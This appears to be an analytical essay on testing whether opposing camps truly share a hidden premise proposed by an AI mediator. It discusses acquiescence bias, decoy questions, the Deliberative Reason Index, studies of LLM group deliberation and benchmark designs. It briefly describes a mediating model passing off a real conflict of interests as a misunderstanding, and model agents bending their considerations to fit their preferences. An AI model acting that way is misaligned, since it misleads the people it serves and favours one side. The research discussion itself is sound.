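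A mediator can also present a real conflict of interests as a misunderstanding. Suppose the parents agree that uniforms reduce bullying, but the school won't pay for them, so somebody else must. A mediator could truthfully report that both parents want children to be safe. If it adds that they have simply misunderstood each other, it is wrong, because the parent facing the bill understands the situation. The mediator's mistake makes that parent's continued objection look like stubbornness, which benefits whoever isn't paying.

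### When the defences hold

Diplomats sometimes use vague wording on purpose, which they call constructive ambiguity. In the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended the violence in Northern Ireland, the parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists could tell their supporters that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) would give up its weapons, and republicans could say that they had promised only to try. The ambiguity also caused problems. Britain suspended the new Northern Irish government in February 2000 over the lack of progress on disarmament, and the IRA didn't finish disarming until 2005. But the peace mostly held, and the parties might never have signed an agreement that settled the question in 1998.

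This defence works when the negotiators know what they have left unresolved and prefer that to more fighting. The two parents didn't know that the sentence doesn't settle whether families can opt out. If a mediator told them, they might sensibly endorse it anyway. Their agreement would then be an honest truce, but still not evidence of a shared premise.

Imprecise text can also be useful early in a discussion. In research on AI-facilitated consensus from the proceedings of the *20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025), participants found the AI's output "a bit off", and some said this made it easier to speak freely because criticizing it offended nobody. This helps only if people treat the text as a draft to argue with.

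Another defence is that human mediators have the same faults, which is true. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, people also often accepted the asker's framing, and civil servants can smooth over a disagreement without a model's help. This is a good reply to someone who wants to replace a model with an untrained person. It is less convincing for a model that mediates thousands of disputes, because the model's faults may push all of them in the same direction, while a human mediator's faults affect only that mediator's cases. The defence also has no bearing on whether the parties to a particular dispute agree.

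The best defence is that an agreement people create in discussion may be as good as one they discover, since discussion is supposed to change minds. If the parents hear the suggestion that only bullying should count, think about cost and mornings, and accept it anyway, they now share the premise and can look at the evidence. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, people were most likely to change their opinions when they heard about others' experiences, which seems a respectable way to be persuaded.

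For this to hold, the parents need to have heard the case against the premise, the mediator's facts need to be accurate, and the parents should still accept the premise after the conversation. The mediator should also report it as something the parents decided. The premise can't explain why they were arguing, since neither of them believed it then.

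## Testing whether a proposed shared premise is real

A model's proposal that two camps share a premise is a guess about what people in those camps believe. Researchers can check it by asking them, but people say yes too easily, so the test has to give them a fair chance to say no.

### Why a yes is weak evidence

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to favor answers like "yes", "true" or "agree", whatever the question. To measure it, researchers write a statement and its negation and show each to a random half of the sample. Without the bias, the share who accept the statement should match the share who reject its negation.

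*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examines experiments of this kind by Hill and Roberts, who tested 53 questions in the United States and China, many of them about political rumours. For all but one question, the original wording made the belief look more common than the negated wording did. In the autumn of 2016, the director of the FBI told Congress about newly found emails linked to Hillary Clinton. In the question about this, 64% of people accepted the statement that it had happened, but only 22% rejected the statement that it hadn't.

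One explanation is that people agree by default when they don't know how to answer. That is a problem for surveys about hidden premises, since many people will never have considered them. It also matters who responds. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces one pattern in the earlier results to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and finds that questions designed to catch inattention don't fully solve the problem.

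The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a vague description that fits almost anyone as an accurate account of oneself. Forer demonstrated it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) with a class of 39 psychology students. They filled in a questionnaire about their interests and hopes, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the sketch an average rating of 4.26 for how well it revealed their personality, and they marked an average of 10.2 statements as true. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

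A proposed shared premise is probably trivial if testers can't find anyone who rejects it. "You want what is best for the children," for example, would fit parents who disagree about school uniforms just as well as the camps it was written for. A psychologist can expose a Barnum statement, a description vague enough to fit almost anyone, by showing that it fits other people equally well. But a shared premise should fit both camps, so testers have to include people outside them. In the free-will dispute, these could be compatibilists, who reject the premise that free will is incompatible with determinism.

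Forer also thought that people were easier to mislead about a whole sketch than about its individual statements. That is a reason to ask people about one premise at a time rather than about a paragraph containing several.

### A test with members of both camps

Suppose a model proposes that supporters and opponents of school uniforms both assume that "schools should judge a uniform policy solely by its effect on bullying". Testers recruit 100 people from each side, none of whom has discussed the premise with a mediator.

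Researchers begin by asking half of each camp whether they agree with the premise. The other half see its negation, "schools should consider more than bullying when they judge a uniform policy". In an invented example, 80% of the supporters who see the premise agree with it, while 40% of those who see the negation reject it. If the bias toward agreeing adds equally to agreement with both versions, the best estimate of support for the premise is halfway between the two figures, at 60%, rather than the 80% found by asking only the first question. With 50 people per version, the margin of error is about nine points either way.

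Next, each person who accepted the premise restates it in their own words. A reviewer who doesn't know the person's camp judges whether the restatement means the same thing. A parent who writes "bullying is what matters most" has accepted a weaker claim, because "most" allows cost to matter too. Showing some restatements to the other camp would also help, in case the two camps read the premise differently.

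The testers then state the premise precisely and ask again, using specific cases. For example, they might describe a trial that found uniforms have no effect on bullying but save each family £100 a year, then ask whether the school should require uniforms, leave the choice to families, or do something else. Anyone who thinks only bullying counts shouldn't treat the savings as a reason to require uniforms. If most supporters do, they don't hold the premise, whatever they said at the start.

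*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) uses questions like this to find hidden disagreements after meetings. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch", and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version that the client uses, but the engineer studies the modern one, PyTorch. A model reads the meeting transcript and writes multiple-choice questions, which the participants answer separately. Different answers reveal a disagreement, so no model has to judge whether there is one. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, a small model trained for this purpose found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced.

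Having a model write questions also worked better than having it list the disagreements. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 300 invented dialogues in which they had planted disagreements. GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 32 out of 100 when it listed disagreements and 49.5 when it wrote questions. The specially trained model reached 51.8. Another model played the participants, so the scores depend partly on how well it played them. Even the best models missed many of the planted disagreements, mainly because the dialogue didn't reveal what the speakers were privately thinking. Testers who rely on a model alone may therefore miss cases worth asking about.

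The next step is to test whether people would change their conclusion if the premise were false. Testers can ask a supporter, "If other things matter besides bullying, is less bullying still a good enough reason to require uniforms?" and then, "Would you still want uniforms?" The first question tests whether the argument depends on the premise, and the second tests whether the supporter's conclusion does. A supporter might admit that the argument has failed and still want uniforms because mornings are difficult. For that supporter the premise isn't a crux, and rejecting it wouldn't end the dispute.

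Testers should mix in decoys, statements they have good reason to think are not shared premises. Some should be agreeable but trivial, like "school rules should serve children's interests". Others should sound relevant even though neither side's argument needs them, like "schools should follow what neighbouring schools do". If 55% of each camp accepts the second decoy, 60% acceptance of the real candidate is weak evidence that it is a shared premise.

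Testers should also give the model decoys, which are disputes with no known shared premise, and count how often it proposes one anyway. These counts are imperfect because some of the disputes may have a shared premise that nobody has found yet. It would be safer to include some pairs of arguments written to rest on different assumptions.

The result will rarely be a simple yes or no. If 60% of supporters and 35% of opponents accept the premise in its precise form, reporting those figures is more accurate than saying the camps share it. With only two parents, the testers can't compare random halves of a camp, so most of the evidence has to come from the restatements and the specific cases.

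### Why a good detector can give a bad list

A model can be fairly accurate and still produce a list that is nearly half wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it evaluates ten candidate premises, three of which the camps share. It accepts 80% of the shared premises and 30% of the others. On average, its list will contain 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 shared premises and 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 unshared ones, so only 2.4 out of 4.5, or about 53%, will be shared.

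A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would keep 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92 of the real premises and 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 of the false ones, so about 75% of the remaining list would be real. But the two checks together would find only 64% of the real premises, compared with 80% with the model alone. A third such check would make the list 89% real but lose almost half the real premises.

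A second check is much more useful if its mistakes are independent of the first's. The same model with a slightly different prompt may accept everything it accepted the first time, which would leave the share of real premises on the list at 53%. Members of the two camps are a better check, but even their mistakes aren't fully independent of the model's, because a false premise that sounds plausible is one that a model will propose and people will accept. Asking about negations and specific cases helps partly because the answers depend less on how plausible the premise sounds.

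The list also gets worse if shared premises are rare. If only one of the ten candidates is real, the model's list will be about 23% real, and about 44% after the second check. We can use decoys to measure how often a model accepts false premises, and disputes with a known shared premise to measure how often it finds real ones. But nobody knows what fraction of the premises that models consider in real disputes are shared, so we can't yet calculate what fraction of a model's list is real.

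### The Deliberative Reason Index

The tests so far concern one premise at a time. The Deliberative Reason Index more broadly measures whether people who agree about the considerations in a dispute also agree about what to do. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 19 deliberative forums, most of them made up of randomly selected members of the public.

Participants rate or sort about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, including facts, values and personal concerns. They also rank a set of policy options, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate two correlations, one between the two people's views of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. If the two correlations are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent, even if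 the two people disagree about everything.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

index = 1 − 2 × (the average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs),

where the gap is always positive. Here is an invented example with three parents.

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
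| B and C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 0.6. B and C disagree the most, but they are the most consistent pair because they disagree about the options in proportion to how much they disagree about the considerations.

One of the forums, a citizens' jury in Queensland, is an example of a dispute that hid some agreement. The jury discussed the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. The statements included "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree", and the options ranged from laying bitumen to closing the road. Before deliberation, the jurors agreed about the considerations more than their preferences suggested, and the index was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After deliberation, the index was 0.49, and the jurors'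 agreement about the options reflected their agreement about the considerations.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. It didn't rise in a control group that only answered the survey twice. Conformity seems unlikely to explain the rise, because people answered in private, and conforming on the options alone would have lowered the index by widening the gap. In the forums that Niemeyer and colleagues plotted, even pairs who still disagreed became more consistent.

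We would expect a high index if people share the premises that connect considerations to options, but the index doesn't identify those premises or show that they are true.

A low index doesn't show that people lack a shared premise either. Suppose the two parents agree about 29 statements and disagree only about whether uniforms reduce bullying. Their views of the considerations might have a correlation of 0.9. But they both think only bullying matters, so they rank the options in opposite orders, with a correlation of −1. The gap is 1.9 and the formula gives −2.8, although these parents share a premise and both reason correctly from it. (Flechtner gives −1 as the lowest possible value, but the formula gives lower values whenever the average gap is above 1.) The index counts every statement equally, so it can be very misleading about a dispute that depends on one of them.

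The index is therefore better at showing that a group's reasons and preferences no longer match than at explaining why. *deliberr*, an R-universe package for the statistics language R, calculates the index and includes permutation tests, which shuffle the data to see what values could arise by chance.

### The Deliberative Deficit

Flechtner used the index to test whether groups of language models can deliberate about questions with no checkable answer. Each group had five agents, which spoke in random order for two rounds and answered the survey before and after. The twelve topics came from real citizens' assemblies, so survey answers from 407 people were available for comparison.

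Some of the eleven set-ups used a single model, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and two combined models from different developers. Some groups received only a short instruction to deliberate. Others were also told to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. A third set answered the survey twice without discussion. Five runs of every combination made 1,980 runs in total.

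The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which rewards respect and justification, close to the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But even with the fuller instructions, discussion raised the models' Deliberative Reason Index by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The 95% confidence interval for the models ran from just below zero to 0.076. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Discussion lowered the index on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, which are more ethically contested.

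The models' answers also differed less to begin with. Flechtner measured diversity by the average distance between two members' survey answers. Before discussion, this distance was about 6.5 for the models, compared with 18.8 for people. Discussion reduced it by 1.2 for people and increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 for the models. In the transcripts, the models rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same view.

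The design partly explains the low starting diversity. Flechtner set the models to choose their most likely answer each time, so five copies of one model with the same prompt were bound to answer alike. But mixing models from different developers raised diversity only to about 9.5, so the design doesn't explain all of it.

Flechtner tried to fix this with personas in a pilot of 60 discussions. He sorted real participants into five clusters by their views of the considerations, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each agent one description. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, possibly because every cluster got one agent regardless of size. On one topic, the clusters had 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people. The index still didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the options, whereas people had moved closer on both,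 and more on the options.

Flechtner concludes that the models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. The result is consistent with that but doesn't establish it. The agents could also have moved closer on considerations because they were persuaded, and kept their rankings because the persona prompt told them to hold their viewpoint consistently. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because citizens' assemblies give people information and much more time than two rounds allow. The models are now about a year old, but the study still gives a good reason not to use simulated camps in place of real ones when testing a premise.

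Flechtner's argument about endorsement is more important here, and it doesn't depend on how well models deliberate. The people who used the Habermas Machine ranked its statements highly. They might have done so because they had considered one another's reasons and worked out a common view, or because the model had found wording acceptable to everyone. Endorsement would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish constructed common ground from apparent common ground. Flechtner suggests that something like the Deliberative Reason Index could help, and doesn't say that the machine's results are wrong.

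This seems right, but a rise in the index wouldn't show whether people had discovered a premise they already held or adopted a new one. To find out, researchers would still have to ask people about the premise before showing them the statement.

### Is there a direct benchmark?

No published benchmark seems to score models on finding hidden premises that opposed camps share. The work on cruxes excludes shared premises by design. When Reber and colleagues had a model compare two forecasts, the prompt required each crux to come with two directly contradictory premises. Dai and colleagues scored only questions about future events.

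Some related work looks for agreement between opponents. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) suggests that its data could help identify values shared by both sides of a controversy. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) represents each argument as a list of stances on relevant concepts and compares its output with human annotations. In its example, two arguments conflict over hunting for food, but both oppose trophy hunting and favour sustainability. Neither argument necessarily depends on these points of agreement.

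*TruthSplit* (2026) comes closer because it traces the reasoning of several perspectives from core values to conclusions and marks where they converge, but language models make those judgments. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) looks for peace agreements that Israelis and Palestinians could both accept, built from eight clauses on matters such as settlements and water. That is agreement on an outcome, which two sides can accept for completely different reasons.

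The most relevant system may be the one in Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2025), which uses several language models to extract stated and unstated premises from podcast interviews about AI. Of the 1,943 conclusions it found, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgments unstated, but only 9% of their factual claims, so definitions and values are probably the best places to look for hidden premises. The paper then lists the points on which two speakers conflict, and mentions agreement only in passing. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two AI researchers with opposite views of the danger, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but hardly anybody would deny that premise. Two people checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of thirty speakers, but they didn't test whether the speakers themselves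 accept the premises attributed to them.

A direct benchmark could use historical disputes whose shared assumption became apparent later. In the nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about how the Earth's motion affects the ether, the supposed medium for light. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought that the Earth passes through the ether almost without disturbing it, while George Stokes thought that the Earth drags the nearby ether along. Both assumed that light needs a medium, and Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity made that assumption unnecessary. The benchmark would give a model arguments from both sides, check whether it proposes the premise that light needs a medium, and count the wrong premises it proposes.

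The test would also need disputes in which one side was right. Alfred Wegener, for example, correctly argued that the continents move, which many geologists denied. Another useful case is a shared mistake that didn't matter to the dispute. Earth-centred and Sun-centred systems of astronomy both built the planets' paths out of circles. Johannes Kepler later showed that the paths are ellipses, but giving up circles doesn't settle whether the Earth moves. A model that proposed circles as the hidden premise would have found a belief that both sides held but that their dispute didn't depend on.

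The main problem with testing models on past disputes is that their training data already contains the answers. A model trained on physics textbooks can identify the ether as the false premise that Fresnel and Stokes shared without analysing their arguments. Researchers could change the names and subject of each dispute, then drop any that the model still recognizes, but the model might use information about the original dispute without being able to name it. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1905, but it would have far less training data, and its score would be weak evidence about current models.

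Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing disputes. They could adapt the method of Liu and colleagues by giving two characters the same unstated assumption, generating an argument in which neither mentions it, and asking another model to find it. The researchers would then know the answer without the model having seen it before, but the arguments would probably be neater than real ones.

The most convincing version would use current disputes. Researchers would publish the premises that several models propose, with decoys mixed in, and only then ask members of both camps about them. This would be slow, and recruiting the right people would be expensive, but the models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand because no one would have given them yet.
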